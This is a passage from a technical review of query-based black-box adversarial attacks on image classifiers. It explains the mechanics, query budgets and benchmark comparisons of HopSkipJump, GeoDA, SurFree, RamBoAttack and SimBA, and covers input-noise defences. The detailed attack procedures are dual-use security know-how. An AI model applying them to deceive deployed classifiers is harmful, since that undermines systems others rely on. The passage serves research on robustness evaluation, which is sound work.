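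The published tests vary where the attack looks for sideways steps, so they don't isolate the effect of the step settings. With the new settings and ordinary random noise, targeted attacks on Inception-v3 brought the perturbation's norm below 25.89 for 3% of 1,000 images after 1,000 queries and for 33% after 15,000. Using low-frequency noise, larger changes where the two pictures differ most, and gradients from a surrogate model raised these shares to 10% and 85%.

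### One iteration of HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack throws away a trial that brings the correct label back, although the answer also contains information about where the border lies. HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, uses both kinds of answer to estimate the border's direction. Iteration t has three parts:

1. **Border search.** The attacker halves the interval between the current misclassified image and the original until the image lies almost on the border. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the recommended precision takes about 26 queries.
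2. **Direction estimate.** The attacker sends b_t slightly altered copies of the border image. Each copy adds a random change uᵢ, and its answer φᵢ counts as +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one. The sum of (φᵢ − φ̄)·uᵢ, where φ̄ is the average answer, then points roughly at right angles to the border, into the region of wrong labels.
3. **Step.** The attacker moves the image in that direction by a length ε_t. If the correct label comes back, the attacker halves the step until the label is wrong again.

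The new image is usually further inside the region of wrong labels, which leaves room for the next border search to bring it closer to the original. The formulas for the step length and the number of queries per estimate are

ε_t = ρ_t/√t and b_t = 100√t,

where ρ_t is the norm at the start of the step. In iteration 1, the first trial step is as long as the whole perturbation and the estimate uses 100 queries. In iteration 25, the step is a fifth of the perturbation's norm and the estimate uses 500 queries. The growing batches make the estimate less noisy as the steps get shorter.

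#### What the convergence proof covers

Chen and colleagues prove that a related procedure converges, but the proof assumes that the attacker knows the exact gradient, that there are only two classes, and that the gradient changes at a limited rate and is never zero on the border. The step length is ρ_t/t^q, with q strictly between ½ and 1. Under these conditions, the perturbation gradually aligns with the gradient at the border, and one minus the cosine of the angle between them is at most a constant times t^(q−1).

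The actual attack uses q = ½, which the theorem excludes, probably because the squares of the relative step lengths then have no finite sum. For any larger q the sum is finite, but at q = ½ it is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. The bound shrinks fastest for q just above ½, so the chosen value is a natural limiting case. Even within its range, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where no small move along the border reduces the distance at first order, and a closer point may exist elsewhere. A separate theorem shows that the estimated direction is right on average as the random changes become very small. Neither theorem gives the number of queries needed to reach a given norm.

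The experimental evidence for the step formula is more direct. On a CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues compared it with steps of ρ_t/t, steps of ρ_t, fixed lengths of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and a search over many lengths at each iteration. The formula with √t gave the best curve. The search used more queries at first but eventually converged at a similar rate. Steps of ρ_t/t and ρ_t were slightly slower, and the fixed lengths did worse. Every version halved a step that failed, so the comparison measures how much a good initial step length helps.

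#### How fast the norm falls

The main experiment compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and Opt, an attack that turns the label-only problem into one of minimising a continuous quantity. It used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The table gives median L2 norms for untargeted attacks.

| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
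| | Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump roughly follows the fourfold rule on CIFAR-10. The product Qρ², which should stay constant under the rule, is 314, 220 and 338 at the three budgets. On ImageNet it falls from about 95,000 to 26,000 and then 14,000, so extra queries reduced the perturbation more than the rule predicts. This may be because the first few estimates are especially poor on large images, or because the border is too curved at such distances for the flat model to apply.

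The Boundary Attack's perturbation norm hardly changes between 1,000 and 5,000 queries on ImageNet, then falls almost twelvefold by 20,000. *Guessing Smart* argues that the attack's original step rule isn't suited to early progress. The result is consistent with that, although the test doesn't separate the rule's effect from that of the rest of the attack.

Targeted attacks need many more queries than untargeted ones. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median norm in targeted attacks was 71.99 after 1,000 queries, 38.79 after 5,000 and 10.95 after 20,000. The last figure is thirteen times the untargeted norm at the same budget. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the arbitrary starting image, which can lead the attack into a bad local minimum.

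The curve can also be read at a fixed perturbation size to compare query counts. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump brought about 70% of images within an L∞ distance of 8/255 of their originals after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries for the same share.

### Dividing the budget among iterations

An attacker with a fixed query budget can make many rough estimates of the border's direction or a few accurate ones. In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the queries among the estimates. Their attack has no step size of the usual kind. After each estimate, the attacker returns to the original image, searches along the estimated direction for the border, and makes the next estimate at the point found there.

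If the border is only slightly curved and the estimates are perfect, the excess of the norm over its minimum shrinks by a factor λ < 1 per iteration, once the attack has run for long enough. With a limited budget B, each estimate also has an error proportional to r_i/√N_i, where N_i is the number of queries spent on it and r_i is the distance to the border in iteration i. Later iterations shrink this error by the same factor λ, so after T iterations the total is proportional to

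λ^(T−1)·r₁/√N₁ + … + λ·r_(T−1)/√N_(T−1) + r_T/√N_T.

The attacker should use more queries on later estimates, because fewer iterations remain to reduce their errors and none remain after the last. Rahmati and colleagues prove that the best division is approximately a geometric sequence, in which each iteration gets λ^(−2/3) times as many queries as the one before.

They use λ = 0.6, so each estimate gets about 41% more queries than the last. For a budget of 1,000 and six iterations, ignoring the few queries for border searches, the allocation is:

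| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 60 | 85 | 119 | 168 | 236 | 332 |

If the distances r_i are all equal, this division makes the error term only about 10% smaller than six equal shares of 167 queries would. The geometric sequence depends on those equal distances. If the distance is still falling, the best ratio between successive query counts is (r_(i+1)/(λr_i))^(2/3), which is smaller than the theorem's ratio. GeoDA's median norm fell by about 27% per iteration between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. At that rate, each estimate should get only about 14% more queries than the one before. The theorem's growth rate is more appropriate near the end, when the norm has almost stopped falling.

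Rahmati and colleagues chose λ by trying several values on ten images outside the test set. Values near 0, which give the whole budget to a single estimate, and λ = 1, which divides it equally among the estimates, both did badly. A single estimate was the worst choice at every budget they plotted, because an estimate at one point on a curved border, however accurate, doesn't give the direction of the nearest point.

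The GeoDA experiments use about 70 queries for the first estimate and let the budget determine the number of iterations, which gives 6 iterations for 1,000 queries, 10 for 5,000 and 14 for 20,000. A larger budget therefore mainly adds iterations at the end. Unlike Square Attack, which rescales its schedule to the budget, GeoDA should produce nearly the same early curve whatever the total budget.

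The test used 350 ImageNet images and ResNet-50. These are median L2 norms, again for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Iterations at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 | 800 |
| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 | 3 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 42 |
| GeoDA, all directions | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 14 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 | 14 |

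GeoDA had the smallest norm at every budget. However, Chen and colleagues had measured norms of 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84 for HopSkipJump on another ResNet-50, lower than those for full-space GeoDA at all three budgets. The test images and perhaps the starting points account for the difference, so norms from separate papers are a poor basis for choosing between these two attacks.

Using few iterations also saves time. Iterations have to run one after another, but the queries within one estimate don't depend on each other, so an attacker can send them together.

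### The case against estimating directions

The perturbation doesn't shrink while an attacker estimates a direction. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer point to the plateaus this causes in the curves of norm against queries. In GeoDA, the last estimate takes nearly 30% of a large budget, or about 5,800 of 20,000 queries. HopSkipJump's plateaus are shorter, but its formulas imply that it completes only about three steps in its first 500 queries.

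SurFree spends nothing on estimates. Each iteration works in a single plane:

1. The attacker draws a random direction at right angles to the current perturbation and to up to 100 previous directions. This direction and the current perturbation span a plane through the original image.
2. The attacker turns the perturbation by an angle θ within this plane and shortens it to cos θ times its length.
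3. If the label is still wrong, a binary search looks for the largest angle that keeps it wrong. Otherwise the attacker tries the opposite sign and smaller angles, and drops the direction if all of them fail.

If the border crosses the plane in a straight line, its closest point to the original is where a perpendicular from the original meets it. For any such line through the current border point, that closest point lies on the circle whose diameter joins the original to the current border point. Turning by θ and multiplying the length by cos θ keeps every trial on this circle, so the attacker only has to search for the angle. The best angle gives the smallest norm available in the plane.

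The attack tries angles of 30°, 20° and 10° with both signs, starting with 30°, so a failed direction uses six queries. Success at 30° would reduce the norm by 13% in one step. The maximum angle shrinks by 2% after a failure and grows by about the same amount after a success. The step length is ρ·sin θ, so this rule adapts the step size to the border without a fixed schedule.

Maho and colleagues also tested how thoroughly to search each direction, using MNIST. Stopping at the first angle that worked, without a binary search, was competitive only early in the attack. A further correction for curved borders added two binary searches per direction and slowed the attack. The standard version, with one binary search per direction, gave the best balance.

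#### Norms at small and large budgets

On 350 ImageNet images and ResNet-18, SurFree's perturbations had a mean norm of 17.38 after 100 queries, 10.22 after 1,000 and 2.72 after 10,000. The tenfold increase from 1,000 to 10,000 queries cut the norm by a factor of 3.8, compared with 3.2 under the fourfold rule. In these runs, SurFree drew directions from the lower frequencies of small image blocks. When it drew them from all pixels, the mean norm was 27.23 after 100 queries and 17.20 after 1,000.

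All attacks began from the same misclassified images. The rivals included QEBA, which estimates directions as HopSkipJump does but searches only low frequencies. The table shows the share of images with a norm of at most 10:

| Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |

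SurFree's lead was large at 500 queries but had almost disappeared by 2,000. QEBA's mean perturbation norm fell below SurFree's at around 3,750 queries. After 10,000 queries, it was 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for a version of HopSkipJump whose batches start at 10 queries, and 4.63 for GeoDA. These are means on ResNet-18, so they aren't comparable with the medians on ResNet-50 above.

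### Why the curves cross

At 500 queries, SurFree has tried dozens of directions and accepted any that helped, while standard HopSkipJump has finished about three steps. An attack that needs a large batch of queries for each step will usually have a larger perturbation at first. Queries in an unfinished batch don't reduce the perturbation, so an attack stopped just before a step looks worse than it would with a slightly larger budget.

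Over a longer run, batches can yield more information per query. On a flat border, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is about 2b/(πd) for a batch of b label queries, when b is much smaller than d. For exact measurements along k random directions, it is k/d. A batch of 1,000 queries is therefore as informative as about 637 exact measurements. If SurFree uses ten queries on each direction, it makes only 100 measurements from the same 1,000 queries. In this model, an attack that used its batches perfectly would reach a perturbation norm about 2.5 times smaller than SurFree's.

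At 10,000 queries, the perturbations from QEBA and SurFree differed by only a factor of 1.3, and those from HopSkipJump and GeoDA were still larger than SurFree's. Real decision boundaries curve, so an estimate made at one point becomes less accurate as the attack moves away from it. The comparison also mixes search spaces, because HopSkipJump searched all pixels while the other three attacks restricted their search directions.

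SurFree's gains also shrink quickly as the perturbation's norm falls. If the decision boundary is flat and the norm is 100 times its minimum, a typical random direction in a 224 by 224 image lets SurFree turn the perturbation by about 14°, which shortens it by 3%. At ten times the minimum, the turn is 1.5° and the gain is only 0.03%. Each direction still takes several queries to test.

Other reversals in ranking between query budgets have different causes. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, Opt's perturbation norm was less than half the Boundary Attack's after 5,000 queries but almost twice as large after 20,000. In Rahmati and colleagues' test, HopSkipJump had a smaller norm than qFool at 5,000 queries (4.01 against 7.52) but a larger one at 20,000 (1.85 against 1.12). GeoDA's low-frequency version led its full-space version by 31% at 1,000 queries but by only 5% at 20,000. A restricted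 search is expected to lose its lead in this way because it makes faster progress early but has a higher minimum norm.

The ranking of the attacks can also change from image to image, so an attacker can't tell from an average curve which method will do best on a particular image. Maho and colleagues show three examples, chosen as easy, medium and difficult for SurFree. On the easy one, a chickadee, SurFree reached a perturbation norm of 0.9 after 1,000 queries, compared with 20.8 for QEBA and 5.8 for GeoDA. On a king penguin, SurFree had the smallest norm after 100 queries, but after 500 its norm was 8.7, compared with 4.8 for QEBA and 4.5 for GeoDA.

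### Images on which the norm stops falling

More queries don't always make the perturbation smaller. In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) looked for "hard cases", pairs of an original image and a starting image for which the perturbation's norm was still above a chosen threshold after 50,000 queries. In one example, where the goal was to make the classifier label a car as a dog, HopSkipJump and a similar attack, Sign-OPT, made no further progress even with 100,000 queries.

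The likely cause is a local minimum, where every small move along the border leads away from the original although a closer misclassified image exists elsewhere. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Vo and colleagues ran each attack 100,000 times from the same starting point. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found the closest point, and HopSkipJump found it in 2.5% of runs. The slopes near a minimum may also be so small that noise dominates the estimated direction.

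RamBoAttack switches methods when progress slows. It starts with HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT and measures how much the perturbation's norm has fallen over a set number of queries. Once the reduction is below a threshold, the attack changes small square blocks of the image, moving each colour value in a block towards its original value by a fixed amount. It sends the new image to the classifier only if the norm has fallen, and keeps it if the label is still wrong. When this also stops helping, the attack returns to direction estimates for the final refinement.

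How far each value moves is another step size. The norm falls slowly if this step is too small, but if it is too large, many values overshoot the original and the norm rises, so the attack needs several passes over the image before the step is short enough to be useful. Vo and colleagues set the first step from the remaining differences between the two images, then divide it by a constant after each full pass.

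On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 50,000 queries, RamBoAttack left about a tenth as many hard cases as HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT at norm thresholds from 0.9 to 1.1. It left about a fifth as many at a threshold of 0.8 and about half as many at 0.7. The smaller advantage at strict thresholds suggests that some of these images have no misclassified neighbour that is much closer, or at least none that the block search could reach.

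Median curves do not show this problem, so Vo and colleagues also report the mean and the success rates at several norm thresholds. They also found that results for the same original image could vary widely with the starting image, and that a start that suited one attack could be bad for another. No known method picks a good start in advance, and trying several uses up queries.

### Comparing directions without locating the border

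Attacks that search for the best direction often measure the distance to the border along each candidate. A binary search with a precision of 0.1% takes about ten queries per direction, or twenty to compare two. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these queries by testing both directions at the same distance from the original image. If only one of the two resulting images is misclassified, its direction has the nearer border and is the better one, so the attacker doesn't need to know either distance exactly.

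The test distance matters because the comparison fails if both labels are wrong or both are right. Suppose a share p of directions reach the border within that distance. The chance that exactly one of two random directions does so is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The best distance is therefore the median of the border distances, which the stronger version of *ADBA* estimates and uses. At the median, half of the comparisons succeed on the first try, with two queries. If the attacker can choose an equally good distance after each failure, a comparison takes four queries on average instead of twenty.

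*ADBA* reports better results than four earlier label-only attacks on all six ImageNet networks tested. It mainly measures the success rate and the number of queries, rather than the perturbation norm after a fixed query budget, so its results belong with the norm-capped experiments and don't extend the curves for HopSkipJump, GeoDA and SurFree.

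## Comparing attacks that chose different compromises

One attack is better than another if it uses fewer queries, leaves a smaller perturbation and succeeds on more images. If it is better on one measure and worse on another, we need an exchange rate between the measures to rank the two. Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with five other attacks in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, and their results include both cases. The last column gives Qρ², the average number of queries times the square of the average perturbation norm, which stays the same when an attack trades queries for norm under the fourfold rule.

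| Attack | Attacker sees | Average queries Q | Average norm ρ | Success rate | Qρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% | 4,410,000 |
| Opt | label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% | 3,460,000 |
| LFBA | label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% | 1,210,000 |
| QL-attack | scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% | 1,930,000 |
| Bandits-TD | scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% | 131,000 |
| SimBA | scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% | 26,000 |
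| SimBA-DCT | scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% | 12,000 |

LFBA is a Boundary Attack that uses low-frequency noise, QL-attack is the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and Bandits-TD is Bandits with both its priors.

SimBA beats QL-attack and Bandits-TD on all three measures, so we can rank it above them without weighing queries against norm. LFBA beats Opt on queries and norm, with the same success rate. The Boundary Attack reached a norm 6% smaller than LFBA's but used four times as many queries. Under the fourfold rule, LFBA could have matched that norm with about 34,000 queries, so it would probably have beaten the Boundary Attack outright if it had run for longer. The rule becomes unreliable near the smallest possible norm, but LFBA could use almost 90,000 more queries than this estimate before reaching the Boundary Attack's total.

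The fourfold rule doesn't cover success rates. Bandits-TD used fewer queries than QL-attack and left a smaller perturbation, but it failed on more images, so the choice between them depends on how much failures matter to the attacker. SimBA-DCT also failed slightly more often than SimBA, on 22 images in 1,000 instead of 14, though the difference could be due to chance. Even if we count each failure as 20,000 queries, the most that the limit of 10,000 iterations allows, SimBA-DCT still uses fewer queries on average, about 1,700 compared with 1,920 for SimBA.

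### Unequal conditions

Guo and colleagues ran LFBA, QL-attack and Bandits-TD themselves, with default settings, and copied the other rivals' figures from earlier papers. The Boundary Attack's figures come from the paper that introduced Opt, a competing attack. The Boundary Attack did much better in other tests on a ResNet-50. After 20,000 queries, its median norm was 2.71 in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 5.13 in Rahmati and colleagues'. A median is usually lower than a mean, but that is unlikely to explain how the same attack reached a smaller norm with a sixth of the queries.

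The targeted comparison includes AutoZOOM, a score-based attack that searches in a compressed representation of the image. It averaged 13,525 queries and a norm of 26.74, against 7,899 and 9.53 for SimBA, and both attacks always succeeded. But AutoZOOM attacked Inception-v3, while SimBA attacked ResNet-50. Inception-v3 takes larger images, which raises the norm by a third for the same average change per colour value. Correcting for this lowers AutoZOOM's norm to about 20, still about twice SimBA's. The difference in queries is harder to interpret. AutoZOOM needed 1.7 times as many as SimBA, but the choice of model could account for that, since Square Attack needed 2.7 times as many on Inception-v3 as on ResNet-50.

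Comparing perturbations by L2 norm also favours SimBA. QL-attack limits the L∞ norm, usually to 0.05 on ImageNet, but doesn't limit the L2 norm. SimBA changes each pixel value it touches by up to 0.2, so its L∞ norm would probably be larger than QL-attack's. Bandits-TD's average of exactly 5.00 suggests that it ran under an L2 cap of 5 and used all of it. If so, the average reflects the cap the experimenters chose and doesn't show how small a perturbation the attack could find.

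#### Access to scores and surrogates

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that three of the rival attacks see only labels, which makes their task harder. A better label-only attack might have closed much of the gap. HopSkipJump, for example, reached a median norm of 2.30 after 5,000 queries, which gives a Qρ² of about 26,000, the same as SimBA's. The comparison is rough because SimBA's figure comes from averages and the images differed.

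Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by what the attacker can see and what data and models the attacker already has. They found that some papers compare a new attack with older attacks that had less information. When they gave one of these older attacks access to surrogate models too, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

An attack that uses more information isn't always better. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks in which the attacker sees only the top class and its score. With up to 100,000 queries, it clearly outperformed NES, the existing attack for that setting. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, outperformed both over most of that range. An attacker who sees scores can ignore them, so a fair comparison for that attacker includes label-only attacks.

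### Averages and failures

Suppose attack A fools the classifier on 80 of 100 images after 200 queries each and fails on the other 20. Attack B also takes 200 queries on each of the same 80 images, and it succeeds on the other 20 after 5,000 queries each. B is at least as good as A on every image, but its average over successful attacks is 1,160 queries, compared with 200 for A.

Counting each failure as 10,000 queries, the full budget, raises A's average to 2,160 and puts the attacks in the right order. This average is still a lower bound, because a failed image needs more queries than the budget allows. Statisticians call the query counts for these images censored. The median is safer, as long as the attack fools more than half of the images and each failure is counted as needing more queries than any success. In this example, the median is 200 for both attacks.

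Average norms that leave out failures can mislead in the same way.

#### Skewed query counts

A few hard images can dominate the mean query count. Suppose attack C needs 100 queries on each of nine images and 9,100 on a tenth, while attack D needs 400 on every image. C has the lower median (100 against 400), but D has the lower mean (400 against 1,000).

SimBA's median was 944 queries and SimBA-DCT's was 582, each about half its mean. Guo and colleagues consider the median much more representative. Lord and colleagues omit means, which they consider inappropriate for distributions with such long tails. That seems too strict, because an attacker who has to fool the classifier on every image will need the mean number of queries times the number of images. An attacker who can choose among many images cares more about the ones that need few queries.

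Means are also less precise. If SimBA's query counts follow a lognormal distribution with its reported median and mean, the mean over 1,000 images has a standard error of about 5%. With 100 images, it is about 15%, enough to reverse a close ranking.

Lord and colleagues plot the number of fooled images against the number of queries. The curve shows how many images took few queries to fool and how many took many, and the gap between the end of the curve and the total number of images is the number of failures. They add 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the test images.

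### Default step sizes

In the linear model's worked example, SimBA fooled the classifier in 600 queries with a norm of 2 at ε = 0.1, and in 150 queries with a norm of 4 at ε = 0.4. Under a norm cap of 4, comparing only query counts makes the second run look four times as efficient, although both runs use the same attack on the same image.

Real comparisons have this problem too. The tests of SimBA-ODS and P-RGF showed that changing an older attack's default settings can remove most of a newer attack's advantage, and sometimes reverse the ranking. Guo and colleagues' comparison may have the same problem, since they ran three rival attacks with default settings.

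Defaults in the code can matter as much as the step size. Lord and colleagues found that some published attacks on Inception-v3 used surrogates built for smaller images without resizing the input. The code still ran, but the objects were at the wrong scale for the surrogates, which therefore gave poorer directions. Lord and colleagues added the missing resizing to the rival attacks as well as their own.

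### Caps imposed afterwards

Suppose SimBA fools an image after 700 accepted steps of 0.2, which gives a norm of 5.29. An evaluator who applies a norm cap of 5 will record a failure. But an attacker who knew about the cap could have chosen ε = 0.15. In the linear model, the attack would then have taken 933 accepted steps and ended with a norm of 4.58, within the cap.

Lord and colleagues object to this practice. They argue that the evaluator should first adapt the attack to the cap by scaling the perturbation back during the search, which is called projection.

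If the perturbation's norm is at a cap of 5, for example, a step of 0.2 at right angles to the perturbation raises the norm to 5.004, and projection back to 5 then shrinks every change by 0.08%. The attack can therefore continue at the cap by gradually replacing old changes with new ones.

The linear model estimates how much this helps. Let S be the total change so far, which equals Tε until the attack reaches the cap. Each step after that adds ε to S, but shrinking the older changes removes about S·ε²/(2·cap²). When the attack first reaches the cap, S equals cap²/ε, so a step loses ε/2, half of what it adds. The net gain falls to zero when S reaches twice that value. The image in the example would need about 785 accepted steps instead of 700, and the attack would succeed with a norm of 5.

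Projection makes success rates under a cap fairer to compare but average norms less informative, because many successful perturbations end exactly at the cap, even if the attack could have found smaller ones with a shorter step.

A norm-minimising attack tries to shrink the perturbation whatever the cap is, so applying a cap afterwards does it little harm. Guo and colleagues applied such a cap to LFBA in a test on a commercial service. They counted an LFBA run as successful if its perturbation's norm was no higher than the largest in any successful SimBA run, which was a lenient limit for LFBA.

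### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) removes some of these differences by running many attacks from one code base on the same images and networks. The expanded journal edition, published in 2025, covers 16 score-based attacks, 13 decision-based attacks and 30 that use only surrogate models. The surrogate-only attacks account for 13,332 of its 14,950 evaluations, so its evidence on queries comes from the other 1,618.

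The main tests cap the perturbation at 0.03 in the L∞ norm or 3 in the L2 norm, and the number of queries at 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. On ImageNet, the query-based attacks use 1,000 images, one from each class. Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests with five such random sets and found that the overall results and rankings hardly changed, although results for single images varied widely.

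Some bias remains in the benchmark's comparisons. Zheng and colleagues used the original papers' settings where they could and searched for reasonable values elsewhere, so some attacks may be better tuned than others. Their average and median query counts also include only successful attacks.

One way to compare how hard different networks are to attack is to divide the average number of queries by the success rate. This understates the queries used in failed attacks. If an attack fools half the images after 500 queries each, the ratio is 1,000. With a budget of 10,000 queries per image, the attacker uses 10,500 queries per fooled image, because there is on average one failure for each success.

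#### Changing the norm cap

Zheng and colleagues ran the score-based attacks at perturbation caps from 1/255 to 32/255. At the tightest cap, no attack fooled the classifier on more than 31% of the images. At the loosest cap, NES succeeded on 79% of the images and every other attack succeeded on all of them. Comparing attacks at either extreme is therefore of little use in deciding which is better.

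Four attacks that combine queries with surrogates (MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack) did best across the range of perturbation caps. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these four beat the others at every cap, but their figures suggest an exception at 1/255, where Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, fooled 31% of images, the same share as MCG.

The test excluded decision-based attacks because they start from a misclassified image and have no comparable cap on perturbation size. But their success rates at each cap could have been calculated from the norms of their final perturbations.

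#### Changing the query budget

Zheng and colleagues also tracked the success rates of untargeted L∞ attacks on ResNet-50 as the number of queries grew. Among the score-based attacks, the same four were the fastest to reach high success rates. Square Attack was the best of the random-search attacks, and SignHunter was the quickest of those that estimate gradients. AdvFlow had a low success rate with few queries but a high one with many, so its ranking depends on the query budget.

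The decision-based attacks were compared by the mean squared error between the altered and original images. CISA, which also uses a surrogate, reduced this error most at small query counts. SFA and RayS reached low errors quickly, while Opt and Sign-OPT still had high errors after many queries. However, mean squared error depends on the L2 norm, so it may rank these attacks differently from the L∞ norm, which they were supposed to limit.

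These results suggest that attacks with good surrogates can outperform others across most query budgets. Rankings among attacks with similar access are less stable. For example, QEBA overtook SurFree in the label-only experiments.

The advantage of surrogate-based attacks may also depend on easy test conditions. *TransferBench* covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including targets that resist attacks and more varied pairings of surrogates and targets. Existing attacks that combine several surrogates did not generalize well to the harder settings, and refining the perturbation with queries helped little or not at all. A low query count may therefore result mainly from surrogates that resemble the target. Testing this requires also running the same surrogate attack without query-based refinement.

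### What a comparison needs to report

A single average for queries and another for norm place an attack at one point, but its success rates over a grid of query budgets and norm caps show the whole trade-off. How to fill the grid depends on the attack:

- A norm-minimising attack usually needs only one run per image.
- A norm-capped attack needs a separate run for each cap. If its schedule depends on the budget, as Square Attack's does, it also needs one for each budget.
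- An attack like SimBA needs a suitable step size for each combination of budget and cap.

The linear model shows how much the last requirement matters. SimBA used roughly four queries per accepted step in some tests. At that rate, a budget of B queries allows a total change of εB/4 with step size ε, and the perturbation cap allows cap²/ε without projection. The best step size makes these two limits equal, so ε = 2·cap/√B.

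| Norm cap | Query budget B | Best step size ε | Largest total change with best ε | Largest total change with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.10 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.04 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.40 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 0.20 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.08 | 200 | 80 |

An image that needs a larger total change is harder to attack. The usual step of 0.2 is ideal in two of the six settings, but with a cap of 2 and 10,000 queries it reaches only a fifth of the possible total change. Researchers should choose the step sizes on separate images, as Lord and colleagues did for their single default, so that the tuning doesn't make the results look better than they are.

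For norm-minimising attacks, a curve of perturbation norm against queries can replace the grid if it also shows the spread across images. Plotting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at each query count would show whether the attack stalls on hard images, which the median alone would not.

Either format also needs to include the target network, the norm, what the attacker knows and how failures are treated. Using the same images and, where relevant, the same starting images for every attack lets researchers compare results image by image, so that differences in image difficulty aren't mistaken for differences between attacks. Suya and colleagues also recommend accounting for the attacker's computing time, since an attack that saves queries by doing long calculations between them may finish later than one that sends more queries.

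## Defended classifiers and commercial services

Most classifiers in the experiments so far return exact scores and answer every query. An operator can instead add noise to the answers, refuse queries that resemble earlier ones, or distort the scores. These defenses all hinder attackers most when they take small steps, so a small perturbation requires more queries than the fourfold rule suggests.

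### How noise raises the price of a small step

Suppose every score carries fresh random noise with standard deviation σ, and a good step lowers the true score by Δ. To judge the step, the attacker subtracts one noisy score from another, and the difference has a noise of √2·σ. If Δ is much smaller than σ, the comparison is little better than tossing a coin. Sending each image n times and averaging the answers reduces the noise to σ·√(2/n). For the change to stand z standard deviations clear of the noise, the attacker needs

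n = 2z²(σ/Δ)².

With Δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.04, a single comparison is correct 57% of the time. Raising that to about 98% (z = 2) takes 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 queries per image.

In the linear model, Δ = aε, so halving the step size quadruples the repeats and doubles the number of steps. The total number of queries grows as 1/ε³. The norm shrinks only in proportion to √ε, so halving it takes 64 times as many queries, compared with four times as many without repeats. The table uses a starting margin of 0.8, a = 0.05, σ = 0.04 and z = 2, and ignores the few comparisons that still go wrong.

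| Step size ε | Change in score Δ | Repeats n | Norm ρ | Queries without noise | Queries with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 512 | 1.26 | 240 | 122,880 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 128 | 1.79 | 120 | 15,360 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 32 | 2.53 | 60 | 1,920 |

Skipping the repeats saves queries, but the final norm is no longer small. Suppose the attacker makes one fresh comparison per direction, stepping forwards if the score seems to fall and backwards otherwise. Wrong steps then cancel most of the right ones, and the final norm is about √(√π·mσ)/a, which doesn't depend on ε. In this example it is 4.8 at any step size small enough for noise to dominate, so shorter steps would add queries without reducing the norm.

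### Small random changes to every incoming image

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested a defence that takes one line of code, in which the operator adds Gaussian noise to every colour value before classifying an image. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made the margin vary with an average standard deviation of 0.04, the value of σ in the example above.

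Stronger noise causes a greater loss of accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of images correctly without noise, 76.10% with pixel noise of 0.001, 75.47% with 0.01 and 73.91% with 0.02. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network's accuracy fell from 91.34% without noise to 90.57% at 0.01 and 87.56% at 0.02. By comparison, a ResNet-50 that underwent adversarial training, which means training on altered images, reached 57.9% on ImageNet.

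Byun and colleagues then attacked 250 ImageNet images, limiting the L2 norm of each perturbation to 5. Each cell in the table gives the success rate after 5,000 queries, then after 20,000.

| Attack | No defence | Pixel noise 0.001 | Pixel noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 74.0%, 74.4% | 27.2%, 50.4% | 8.4%, 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | 94.8%, 95.2% | 46.4%, 68.4% | 8.4%, 10.4% |
| Bandits | 94.0%, 98.4% | 7.2%, 8.4% | 15.2%, 16.4% |
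| HopSkipJump | 64.0%, 99.6% | 13.6%, 32.4% | 6.4%, 8.4% |
| GeoDA | 50.0%, 72.0% | 8.4%, 9.2% | 7.2%, 7.6% |
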